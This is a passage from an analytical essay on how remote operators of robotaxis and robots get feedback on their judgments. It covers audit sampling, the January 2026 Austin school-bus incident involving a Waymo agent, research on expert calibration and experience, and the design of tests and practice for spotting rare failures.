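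Dunn and colleagues' explanation would still be a concern for remote operators, because an operator who finishes one street scene and immediately receives another spends the wait for feedback looking at a very similar picture. But the volunteers in both studies were learning artificial categories from scratch, so neither study shows how many seconds operators can wait before the delay harms their learning. Longer delays cause trouble whichever explanation is right. An operator who gets feedback on an answer weeks later has seen hundreds of other scenes since and may not remember the one in question.

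### Choices that hide their own results

When an operator refuses to let a robot proceed, she loses the evidence that would have shown whether she was right. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) to explain why people keep trusting judgments that predict badly. They mainly used a mathematical model of selection decisions, such as hiring. A manager who wants to know how good her judgment is will look at what share of the people she hired did well. That share depends partly on her skill, but also on how many applicants would do well if hired and how many she accepts. If most applicants are good, most of her choices will work out even if she chooses at random.

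The same reasoning applies to an operator who decides whether cars may proceed. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 requests, 50 of which would be unsafe to approve, and each refuses 100. One refuses at random, while the other recognises most of the unsafe requests.

| | Unskilled operator | Skilled operator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases refused | 5 | 40 |
| Safe cases refused | 95 | 60 |
| Safe cases approved | 855 | 890 |
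| Unsafe cases approved | 45 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that were safe | 95% | 98.9% |

The unskilled operator can correctly report that 95% of the cars she sent forward were safe to go, but she will never find out that 95 of her 100 refusals were unnecessary.

She may not notice her 45 dangerous approvals either, because most unsafe moves do no harm. If one in 100 leads to a collision, there is a 64% chance that none of the 45 will. She would then see no bad results in 900 approvals. Her skilled colleague has a nine in ten chance of seeing none either, so the two operators could have almost the same experience even though she is guessing.

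Selective feedback does not always prevent learning, however. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist, 2007) compared people who received feedback on every case with people who received it only for some cases, depending on their own decisions. The second group's later decisions were no worse. The researchers concluded that people fill in a missing outcome with the one they expected, so they remember a rejected case much like one that turned out badly.

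Filling in the gaps works as long as the operator's expectations are roughly right. An operator who already knows which flooded streets a car can cross loses little by not seeing what would have happened on the ones she refused. If she wrongly believes that every large puddle is deep, she assumes each refusal prevented a breakdown and becomes surer of the mistake. The experiment supports relying on operators who have learned the basics from full feedback, but it gives less reason to rely on an operator's judgment about a kind of failure if she has only ever had feedback on the cases she approved.

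Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people who have bad luck with an option early on avoid it and so never see the later results that would correct their impression. An operator who sends a car through a puddle and sees it stall may then refuse every puddle. An operator who is too optimistic keeps approving them and eventually gets some bad results. Experience therefore corrects excessive optimism more readily than excessive caution, provided that the operator can see the bad results.

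An operator can also miss how much better she might have done. Hogarth and colleagues point out that managers notice when an employee fails to finish a task, but when the work gets finished, they are unlikely to see how much more the employee could have done. Likewise, an operator who holds a car for two minutes learns that two minutes was long enough, but not whether twenty seconds would have been.

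### When the vehicle also decides

A robotaxi's own decisions make an operator's results harder to interpret. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests for help before an agent answers, and they can reject an agent's advice. When a car does take the advice, the agent then returns to the pool of available agents.

Suppose an agent is still studying a blocked lane when the car finds its own way through. If she was about to suggest the same route, she has some evidence that she was right. If she was about to tell the car to wait, she may conclude either that she was too cautious or that the car took a risk. If her answer arrives just as the car moves off, she may credit herself with a decision that the software made. A record of whether she or the software made the decision, and when, would remove this confusion.

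A rejected suggestion is just as hard to interpret unless the display shows the reason. The car may have found the path unsafe from the start, or someone may have stepped into it a moment later. An accepted suggestion is only weak evidence that the operator chose well, because the car checks whether it can follow the path safely at that moment, not whether the path is the best way out.

Waymo's agents may often see the immediate result of a path suggestion. In McNamara's example of the car that waited for a cyclist, the car backed up to make room once the road was clear, and the agent then proposed that it rejoin the road, which it did. An agent in that position sees the result of the first suggestion and can respond to it. The seven companies do not say in their letters how long the video stays open, or whether anyone later tells agents about problems that appeared after they left.

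### What the companies review

The letters do describe how managers check operators' work, in varying detail. Here is what the companies told Markey:

| Company | What it measures or checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Records every session and tracks how efficiently and how well specialists work with its tools | Investigates how an error occurred and may change the tools or the process |
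| May Mobility | Searches a database for sessions that staff could have handled better, and managers watch live shifts | Turns the event into a simulation and counsels the operator individually |
| Motional | Successful completion of sessions, and the time taken to connect and resolve a request | Provides regular training, including on new situations |
| Nuro | Monitors and audits interactions continuously | Uses reviews to analyse safety and improve the service |
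| Tesla | Audits selected sessions weekly, and trained leads check random cases for correct actions | Takes an operator with a knowledge gap off duty for coaching |
| Waymo | Correctness and handling time, with quality checks on a sample of events | Holds monthly coaching sessions, and requires retraining after mistakes |
| Zoox | Tests and audits performance, and supervisors watch in real time | Gives immediate support and feedback where appropriate |

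Some of these measures track correct decisions more closely than others. Motional counts a session as successful when the operator completes it, but if that only means the car got moving, completion is just a proxy for a correct decision. Tesla's leads ask whether the operator took the correct action, and Waymo measures correctness directly. Both measures are better in principle, but they depend heavily on how the reviewer knows what was correct. A reviewer who sees only the same unclear image as the operator may make the same mistake and mark a wrong answer as right.

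Handling time is exact and available for every answer, but someone has to work out whether an answer was correct. An operator who gets a precise figure for speed every day and a comment on accuracy once a month will find it much easier to learn to be fast than to be accurate. McNamara does not explain how Waymo weighs speed against accuracy.

The fifth question in the trace is whether the operator can return to the original scene, and at some companies the answer is also encouraging. May Mobility deletes the raw data streamed to an operator once the session ends, but it records operators' screens throughout their shifts, so a reviewer can show an operator what she was looking at when she answered. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens its tools.

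Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent can return. This shortens the delay before agents get feedback on mistakes the company finds. It could also discourage agents from reporting answers they doubt, and those reports would be an easy source of feedback on cases that auditors didn't select. Aurora promises not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, which should help if specialists believe the promise covers their own errors.

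### How many mistakes an audit exposes

None of the letters gives the share of answers that a company audits. The effect of that share is easy to calculate:

mistakes exposed = answers given × share that are wrong × share audited.

Suppose an operator gives 1,000 answers a month, 2% are wrong, and reviewers audit a random 3% of all her answers. She makes 20 mistakes a month, and the audit exposes an average of 0.6 of them (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.03). In about 55% of months, it exposes none. Over a year, she makes 240 mistakes and learns of about seven.

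This figure assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise 80%, it falls to 0.48 a month. The seven mistakes found in a year, assuming perfect reviewers, will also usually be of several kinds. If a tenth of her errors involve misreading a vehicle's warning lights, even perfect reviewers will find one of these only about every 17 months. By then, the software may have changed, and she may have made the same error more than 30 times.

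The 30 or so answers audited each month are still somewhat useful. About 29 of them are correct, and confirming this helps the operator when she was unsure. A company can also estimate its whole staff's error rate from samples this small by combining many operators' results. But an audit designed to monitor a workforce may not teach the people in it. Reviewers would have to check about 217 of this operator's answers a month, or 22%, to find one mistake a week.

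Monthly coaching delays feedback. If a team leader discusses a whole month's sample in one session, the answers are on average about two weeks old, and the operator has given about 500 more since. Waymo may tell agents about serious errors sooner, since it suspends their certification immediately.

Reviewers can find more mistakes by choosing cases that look suspicious. If they checked 30 answers after which the car called for help again within a minute, and 20% were wrong, they would find six mistakes, compared with an expected 0.6 from 30 random checks. But they would miss mistakes that cause no visible trouble, such as a wrong answer that lets the car drive smoothly away, so a company needs some random audits as well. In her letter for Tesla, Steakley mentions both random checks and weekly audits of selected sessions. This is a sensible combination, although she does not say how Tesla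 selects the sessions.

### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo agent gave a wrong answer of this kind in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence of events.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

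The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

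The result gave the agent no reason to doubt the answer. The car drove on and nobody was hurt, just as would have happened if the bus's signals had really been off and "No" had been correct. The other drivers' behaviour also suggested that the signals were off, since four passed the bus before the agent answered and another followed the Waymo car afterwards.

The absence of a crash is very weak evidence that the answer was right. Suppose 2% of an agent's "No" answers to this question are wrong, and passing a loading bus leads to a crash once in 1,000 times. If no crash follows a "No", the chance that the answer was wrong falls only from 2% to 1.998%. Both figures are invented, but the conclusion hardly depends on them as long as crashes are rare. An agent who treated each uneventful outcome as confirmation would grow more confident on almost no evidence.

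In this case, the feedback the agent needed was available from the start. The question was about lights and stop arms at that moment, so a second look at a clear image could have settled it. The NTSB has not published what the agent's screen showed. The agent may have carelessly misread a clear image, or the view may have been too poor for anyone to answer correctly, in which case more practice would not have helped.

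The wording of the question also makes the mistake ambiguous. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. A reviewer who has only the answer cannot tell which the agent believed. Two separate questions would have shown whether the agent needed help recognising buses or noticing their signals, and the agent could have learned more from a correction.

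The part other drivers played is unclear. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask its question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that one caused the other or explain the agent's answer. Passing traffic is still a tempting cue, because drivers going past a bus usually suggest that it is only parked, but it is a poor guide where many people break the law. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, on the Austin school district's success in reducing such violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year.

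The violations in Austin came to light independently of Waymo's reviews. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on the school district's buses recorded them and that the district reported them to the police. The district had documented 23 by late January. NTSB published its account of the 12 January case on 3 March, 50 days later. Waymo may have found the mistake earlier in its own logs and told the agent, but neither NTSB's account nor McNamara's letter covers this.

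If the bus had carried no cameras, this wrong answer could easily have passed for a right one. The opposite mistake is even harder to discover. If an agent says "Yes" about a parked bus with its lights off, the car waits for no reason and perhaps annoys the drivers behind it, but no camera records a violation. An agent who learned only from complaints would therefore hear about some of the dangerous errors and almost none of the cautious ones. Leaning towards caution is reasonable around children, but she would not know how often she was wrong.

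Companies, like operators, can treat the absence of a collision as evidence of good judgment. In the statement CBS News quotes, Peña defended Waymo's record partly by pointing out that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision. That is relevant to how much harm the incidents did, but it doesn't show that the cars or the agents judged the situation correctly. The law requires drivers to stop for a loading bus whether or not a child is about to step out.

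As of September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear until early 2027. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that investigators have added another Austin incident, from 25 March. Until they finish, it is too early to say whether the agent's error came mainly from the view, the question, the passing traffic or a lapse of attention.

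NHTSA's inquiry into the causes of incidents that followed Waymo's software fix for school buses may help clarify this. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and concerns cars that pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. The car on 12 January did that, but only after a person had given it the wrong answer. Investigators who count such cases as software failures will overlook what agents contributed, while blaming the agents alone may obscure why the software needed help with a bus whose lights were flashing.

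Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. A lack of citations is better evidence than a lack of crashes, because a car can be cited for breaking the law even when no child is in the way. But citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and reported. We also can't tell from them whether agents have become better at answering the question or the cars now send it less often.

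## Testing an operator's skill

A company that seldom learns which answers were wrong may instead judge its operators by how confident they sound, how long they have done the job, and how often colleagues ask them for advice. These signs are related to skill, but too weakly to show whether an operator can recognise a rare failure.

### Confidence and reputation

When people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. Knowing more about a subject does not necessarily reduce this overconfidence. In one study they describe, information technology specialists and students answered questions about information technology with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right figure. The specialists' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges missed the right figure more than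 half the time. The most confident expert in a group tends to be more accurate than the others, but by much less than her confidence suggests.

Reputation often rests on confidence and credentials, so it adds little independent evidence of an operator's skill. Colleagues can hear how fluently she explains her answers, but fluent, consistent reasoning doesn't establish skill, because an astrologer can reason that way too. A wrong answer about a school bus can't harm her reputation if nobody finds out it was wrong.

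A spectacular success can even be a sign of poor judgment. Larrick and Feiler cite research on economists whose extreme forecasts came true, and whose later forecasts were much worse than their colleagues'. People who often make bold guesses will occasionally get one right. An operator may likewise be known for one brilliant diagnosis because people have forgotten her wrong ones.

### Years of experience without better results

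Seniority seems a safer guide, since people usually get better with practice. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) tested whether therapists do, following 170 of them at an American university's counselling centre for an average of 4.7 years. Their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life before every session. The researchers measured each patient's improvement from the first session to the last, in units of the typical spread in scores between patients.

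Patients improved by an average of 0.94 of a unit, about as much as in clinical trials. But this improvement fell by 0.012 with each year of the therapist's experience, or one fewer successful outcome a year for every 148 patients. A decline this small hardly matters to patients. More importantly, therapists did not improve on average, even when the researchers allowed for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment, and therapists' ages and caseloads.

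The results did improve over time for 67 of the 170 therapists. That is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, and a trend based on so few patients will often rise by chance.

The therapists could see their patients' scores throughout, so they had some feedback. But a therapist can tell from a score only that a patient is getting worse, not which of her own decisions contributed. The centre also let therapists use the scores as they saw fit. As therapists gained experience, slightly fewer of their patients left after only one or two sessions. A therapist will almost certainly notice when a patient does not come back, so experience may teach this part of the job more easily.

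The study covered a single centre with mostly young patients, and half the therapists had less than 2.6 years of data. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate it in *Does practice really make perfect?*, and their results also suggested largely no association between experience and outcome. Therapists at another agency seem to have improved with experience. Supervisors there routinely reviewed clients' outcomes with them, according to a Society of Clinical Psychology article with the same title as Goldberg's. The two agencies may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the reviews caused the improvement.

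Therapists view their own progress more favourably. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of over 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had developed professionally over their careers.

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, examined the same question for physicians. They collected 59 articles that related the quality of doctors' work to their age or years in practice. These contained 62 separate evaluations:

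| Doctors' performance with more years in practice | Number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome measured | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, with no relationship for the rest | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No relationship | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, with no relationship for the rest | 1 |
| Better on every outcome measured | 1 |

In all 12 evaluations of medical knowledge, longer-serving doctors knew less. Their patients' health was worse on at least one measure in four evaluations, while three found no relationship between health and length of service. In the strongest of these, which covered 39,007 patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated.

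The review doesn't show that individual doctors get worse, because most of the studies compared older doctors with younger ones, who had trained in a different era. Researchers who found no relationship may also not have published their results. Many of the studies measured whether doctors followed current guidelines. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that experienced doctors might be better at diagnosis or have better judgment in complex cases, which nobody had rigorously assessed. Those are the skills that most resemble expert intuition. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but found that more experienced physicians provided safer care, particularly in surgery.

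Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn their methods in training and do not regularly update them. Remote operators could have this problem sooner, because a robot's software changes much faster than medicine does. Fletcher, who had recently retired from practice, told American Medical News (2005) that older doctors find it easy to feel they are doing the right thing, because patients like their experience and confidence.

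### Forecasters who know how sure to be

Weather forecasting shows that people's confidence can indicate how likely they are to be right. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain is stating how sure she is, and within a day she finds out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that people can make such forecasts reliably. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. This match between how confident people are and how often they are right is called calibration.

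A much larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), had less favourable results. It analysed almost 13 million forecasts from the US National Weather Service and two private companies. The Weather Service's probabilities tended to be too low. In the warmer half of the year, its three-day forecasts gave a 16% chance of rain on average, but it rained 22% of the time. Most of its probabilities failed a strict statistical test of calibration.

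However, with so many forecasts, such a test detects quite small errors. The researchers also counted a missing forecast as 0%, because the service's website did not display a zero chance of rain and seldom displayed 10%. These omissions may explain some of the shortfall. Forecasters are still a good, though imperfect, example of calibration.

Weather forecasting also suits learning better than operating a robot remotely does, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather and the forecaster can always compare it with what happened.

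### Designing the test

A company can test an operator's skill by giving her recorded fallback requests that she has never seen and whose correct answers it has established independently. The recordings should come from the current software version, show only what was on the original operator's screen, and stop when the robot needed an answer.

The operator should have about as long to answer as she would at work, which at Waymo is seconds. If she has several minutes, the test will measure how well she can analyse a case, not whether she recognises it. The company could let her answer again without a time limit to see how much she gains from deliberation. After each timed answer, she should also say how likely she thinks it is to be right.

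The test should include far more ordinary requests than rare failures. Otherwise the operator will expect rare failures and find them more easily than she would at work, as the radiologists did when half the mammograms showed cancer. The most realistic method is to mix recorded cases into an ordinary shift when no real robot is waiting for help.

Some recordings should appear twice, far enough apart that the operator is unlikely to remember her first answer. If each case has only one correct answer and she changes hers on 6 of 30 repeated cases, at least 6 of her 60 answers must be wrong, so her accuracy on those cases is at most 90%. Consistent answers don't show that she is accurate, because she could make the same mistake both times.

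New operators should take the same test after learning how to use the screen and what the possible answers mean. If they read street scenes as well as the experienced operator does, her years in the job have not improved that skill, though she may still be good at it. The company should also score a simple rule on the test. In the earlier dropped-bag example, always blaming the suction cup gives a score of 60%. An operator who also gets 60% may have learned only which cause is more common. The mix of causes in the test has to match the mix at work, or the rule's score will be higher or lower than it would be at work.

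The company should report separate results for the five judgments, each of which needs its own questions and its own source of correct answers.

| Judgment | Example of a test question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the scene | Has the bus extended its stop arm? | Other cameras, or clearer images from moments earlier or later |
| Predicting what the robot will do next | Will the car move within ten seconds? | The rest of the recording |
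| Diagnosing why it failed | Is the cause the suction cup or the camera system? | An engineer's inspection or the robot's logs |
| Choosing a recovery | Should the arm try again or skip the item? | Trials or simulations of both actions |
| Noticing that a case is unfamiliar | Is this a kind of failure you have handled before? | The confirmed cause, compared with the operator's own case history |

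Testing the last judgment requires recordings of new failures that look ordinary and of ordinary failures in odd surroundings. An operator who judges familiarity only by how odd a recording looks would get both kinds wrong.

### Hits, false alarms and calibration

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of how well an operator detects rare failures. If a test contains 20 rare failures among 200 recordings, an operator who never reports one still gets 90% right. The company instead needs her hit rate, which is the share of rare failures that she reports, and her false alarm rate, which is the share of other recordings that she wrongly reports as rare failures. If she reports 16 of the 20, her hit rate is 80%. If she also reports 9 of the other 180, her false alarm rate is 5%.

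A colleague might have a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The two operators are equally good at recognising the failure by the standard measure in signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. The colleague needs less evidence before she reports the failure. The company could therefore get more hits from the first operator by asking her to report doubtful cases, without training her to see anything new.

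False alarms matter more at work than in the test, because rare failures make up a smaller share of the cases. Suppose the failure causes one request in 1,000, or 100 in every 100,000. At her test rates, the first operator would report 80 of those 100 and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of her reports would be right. That may be acceptable if a colleague can check each report in ten seconds, but not if a repair crew has to go out each time.

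To check her calibration, the company groups her answers by how sure she said she was. Here are invented results for 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 80% | 70 | 52 | 74% |
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% |

She is well calibrated when she is unsure, but overconfident when she feels nearly certain. At her stated confidence, her 80 most confident answers would include about 4 mistakes, but they include 16. A manager who checked only the answers she doubted would miss all 16.

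An operator's confidence is useful only if it is higher for her right answers than for her wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. Bickel and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but nobody could use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, one of the measures Bickel and colleagues use, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. The operator in the table scores 0.200. If she had said 73.5%, her overall share of right answers, every time, she would have scored slightly better, at 0.195. Her confidence ratings did worse than this because she was so sure of 16 wrong answers, and squaring makes large errors count heavily. Bickel and colleagues found the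 same weakness in one private company's rain forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which scored worse than forecasting the average frequency of rain every time.

### What 20 cases can show

An operator who recognises 16 of 20 rare failures has a hit rate of 80% in the test, but chance affects which 20 cases she happens to get. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with her result. The Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples, calculates it as

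(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share she got right, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p at 0.8 and n at 20, this becomes (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. She may miss one rare failure in 12, or two in every five.

| Result | Share recognised | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
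| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

An operator who gets all 20 cases right might still miss almost one failure in six in the long run. If the company wants the lower end of the interval to reach 95%, she has to get all of 73 cases right. A small test is better at ruling people out. An operator who recognises only 8 of 20 failures is very unlikely to have a true hit rate of 80%, so the company can safely decide not to rely on her alone.

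Small tests also rank people unreliably. If two operators each have a 70% chance of recognising any given case, there is more than a 20% chance that their scores on 20 cases will differ by at least four. A new operator who scores 12 out of 20 is therefore not clearly less skilled than a veteran who scores 16.

Rare failures may not provide enough recordings for a larger test. At Waymo's mileage, a failure that happens once per 10 million miles would produce about 21 cases a year across the fleet, and a software update could make older cases outdated. Testing more people only partly solves this. If 30 operators each judge the same 20 recordings, the company gets 600 answers, which give a good estimate of how its staff handle those recordings. But it still has only 20 examples of the failure, and the next one may look different.

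### When nobody tried the alternative

Questions about recovery are the hardest to mark. If the original operator told a car to wait and the test-taker would send it around the obstacle, the company can't mark that answer wrong just because waiting worked.

One solution is to simulate what would follow from an operator's decision. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone watched the same recorded run until they chose to intervene by marking a point for the robot to go to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from the moment of intervention and measured how much more of the tunnel the robot explored. This method suits a tunnel, where nothing else moves. On a street, the result would also depend on how simulated drivers and pedestrians reacted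 to the car, and if those reactions were unrealistic, a dangerous decision could look safe.

A warehouse company can test the alternatives on a real robot arm by putting similar bags in a bin and trying each grip many times, since a single trial might succeed or fail by luck. It shouldn't run these tests with anything that could injure someone.

Where neither approach is possible, a panel can judge the answers. Its members should see more than the operator did, including other camera views and the robot's logs, but should not know how the event ended or which answer she gave. People who know that a choice led to a crash tend to think the danger was obvious. The panel should decide which answer or answers are acceptable before anyone takes the test. If its members are the company's most respected operators and have no extra information, the test will measure agreement with people whose skill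 nobody has established.

The panel will disagree about some cases. Leaving these out makes the scoring clearer, but it also makes the test easier than the job, so the company should report how many it removed. Sometimes a rule determines the right answer and nobody has to imagine what would have happened, as with the law on passing school buses in the Austin case.

### Studies of experienced remote operators

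Jiang and colleagues also provide the closest direct comparison between experienced and new operators. They tested 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience of robotics, and 5 experienced people, each on four runs in which the robot had difficulty. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to a wall, while more experienced people waited longer for it to recover and intervened closer to the point the designers had defined as failure.

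This suggests that experience helps people predict what a robot can manage alone. But the evidence is thin, because the experienced group was so small and the researchers grouped people by self-reported background. The published statistics also appear to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which would make the difference between groups look more certain than it is. Because the robot failed in every run, the study can't provide a false alarm rate, which is how often people intervene when a robot needs no help.

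Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, found clearer signs of learning in a different task, driving cars remotely. They studied 25 trainees who drove through Las Vegas for Vay, which employs Hans. Over about 14,300 km, trainees' mistakes led a safety driver in the car to intervene 183 times. These interventions became significantly less frequent with experience and were most common in a trainee's first 200 km. Typical errors included braking late for traffic signs and reacting impatiently to other road users. Trainees practised continuously and knew at once that something was wrong when the safety driver took over. The results show that people can learn to control a car remotely under good conditions, but they don't show that people learn to recognise rare failures.

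Other recent experiments with remote operators tested interfaces, not the operators' skill. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a trial of a command-based interface with 14 people, most of whom had extensive experience of remote operation. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people compare three ways of guiding automated cars past road works, with requests for help from up to four cars at once.

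None of these studies measures intuition for rare failures, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 is known to do so. Researchers could adapt Jiang and colleagues' method to measure this by adding many runs in which the robot recovers unaided and a few with failures that even experienced operators seldom see. They would need to recruit far more than five experienced people, which may be difficult for researchers outside the companies that employ them.

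## Supplying practice and feedback that the job does not give

An operator may meet a rare failure less than once a year, but whenever it occurs anywhere in the fleet, the company gets a recording that it can show to all its operators, along with the answer that engineers later confirmed. Radiologists, airport security officers and Marines already practise on prepared cases, and researchers have measured some of the results.

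### Replays and simulations

Companies can create practice in four main ways:

| Method | What the operator does | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Answers a recorded request, then learns the confirmed answer | More cases, with prompt feedback |
| Simulation | Handles a failure that engineers have modelled on a computer or staged | Cases too rare or dangerous to wait for, and the results of different choices |
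| Inserted test cases | Answers recorded requests that arrive among live ones | A higher prevalence of rare failures during ordinary work |
| Panel comparison | Compares her answer and reasons with those of experienced people | Feedback on the cues she used, even if nobody knows the outcome |

None of these methods can replace missing cues, so if the display shows no sign of what caused a failure, the company has to improve the display first.

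To turn the Austin school bus case into a replay, a company would stop the recording when the car sent its question, give the operator a few seconds to answer, and then show her a clear view of the bus's lights and stop arms. It shouldn't let the recording run on instead, because the uneventful ending would seem to confirm a wrong answer.

She also needs contrasting cases. If the lights are flashing in every replay with a bus, she can learn to answer "Yes" without looking at them. A better set would include buses with their lights flashing and buses with them off, with other drivers passing the bus in half the recordings of each kind. She would then have to look at the lights, because she couldn't infer the answer from passing traffic.

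A simulator can show the operator where a different path would have led, which a replay can't. Engineers can also change one detail, such as adding a cyclist, and run the scene again. In a warehouse, they can stage a real failure by fitting a worn suction cup to an arm and filming the arm as it drops bags. Staged failures are especially useful for practising diagnosis because the engineers know the cause.

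Several people can also practise on the same live case. According to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, new radiologists at BreastScreen Australia, the national screening programme, must do 2,000 "shadow reads" before they report mammograms on their own. A robot company could similarly copy a live request to ten other operators but send the robot only the on-duty operator's answer. One rare failure would then give 11 people practice, provided they all learned the correct answer afterwards.

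### Known cases in live work

Airport security officers seldom see a real gun or bomb in a bag. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). An officer who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was artificial. Officers also train on computers away from the checkpoint. Several studies cited in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* show that they need this training when they start and regularly afterwards to keep their detection rates high.

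Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. But the system's performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how large the gain is or which settings work best. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that some of the images look unrealistic. An officer could learn to recognize projected images without getting better at spotting guns.

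Laboratory studies show more clearly how inserted cases work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tried short bursts of practice with common targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback on them. Interspersed with these were ten blocks of 40 images in which half the images had a target and the volunteers received feedback after each image. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones.

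They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them readier to report a target. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts also improved their ability to tell the images apart. However, Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. If the same is true of fallback requests, a burst at the start of a shift may no longer help by the end.

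Becker and colleagues tested whether spreading out the extra cases works as well. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary displays contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in a block halfway through or scattered among the others. Both arrangements raised the detection rate similarly. In a later experiment with two possible targets, scattered cases raised the detection rate from 69% to 74% overall, and from 71% to 79% for the target that the researchers inserted more often. False alarms stayed below 2%.

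These experiments added many cases. In the first one, the scattered cases raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If a failure causes one fallback request in 1,000, a company would have to insert about 52 cases of it per 1,000 live requests to raise its share to 5% of all requests. Raising ten equally rare failures to 5% each at the same time would take 980 inserted cases per 1,000 live requests, almost doubling the operator's work.

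That time might be better spent having a second person check live answers. Chen and Howe compared these two uses of time. In one condition, pairs of volunteers searched the same images and a third person settled their disagreements. In the other, each image had only one initial searcher, who used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. Searchers given the extra images found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with a target from images without one. Only 14 people did the initial searching, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Chen and Howe still decided they could not recommend a trial in clinics.

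Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and confirmed that people become more reluctant to report targets when targets are rare. This reluctance was greater in studies that gave feedback after every case. One likely reason is that nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

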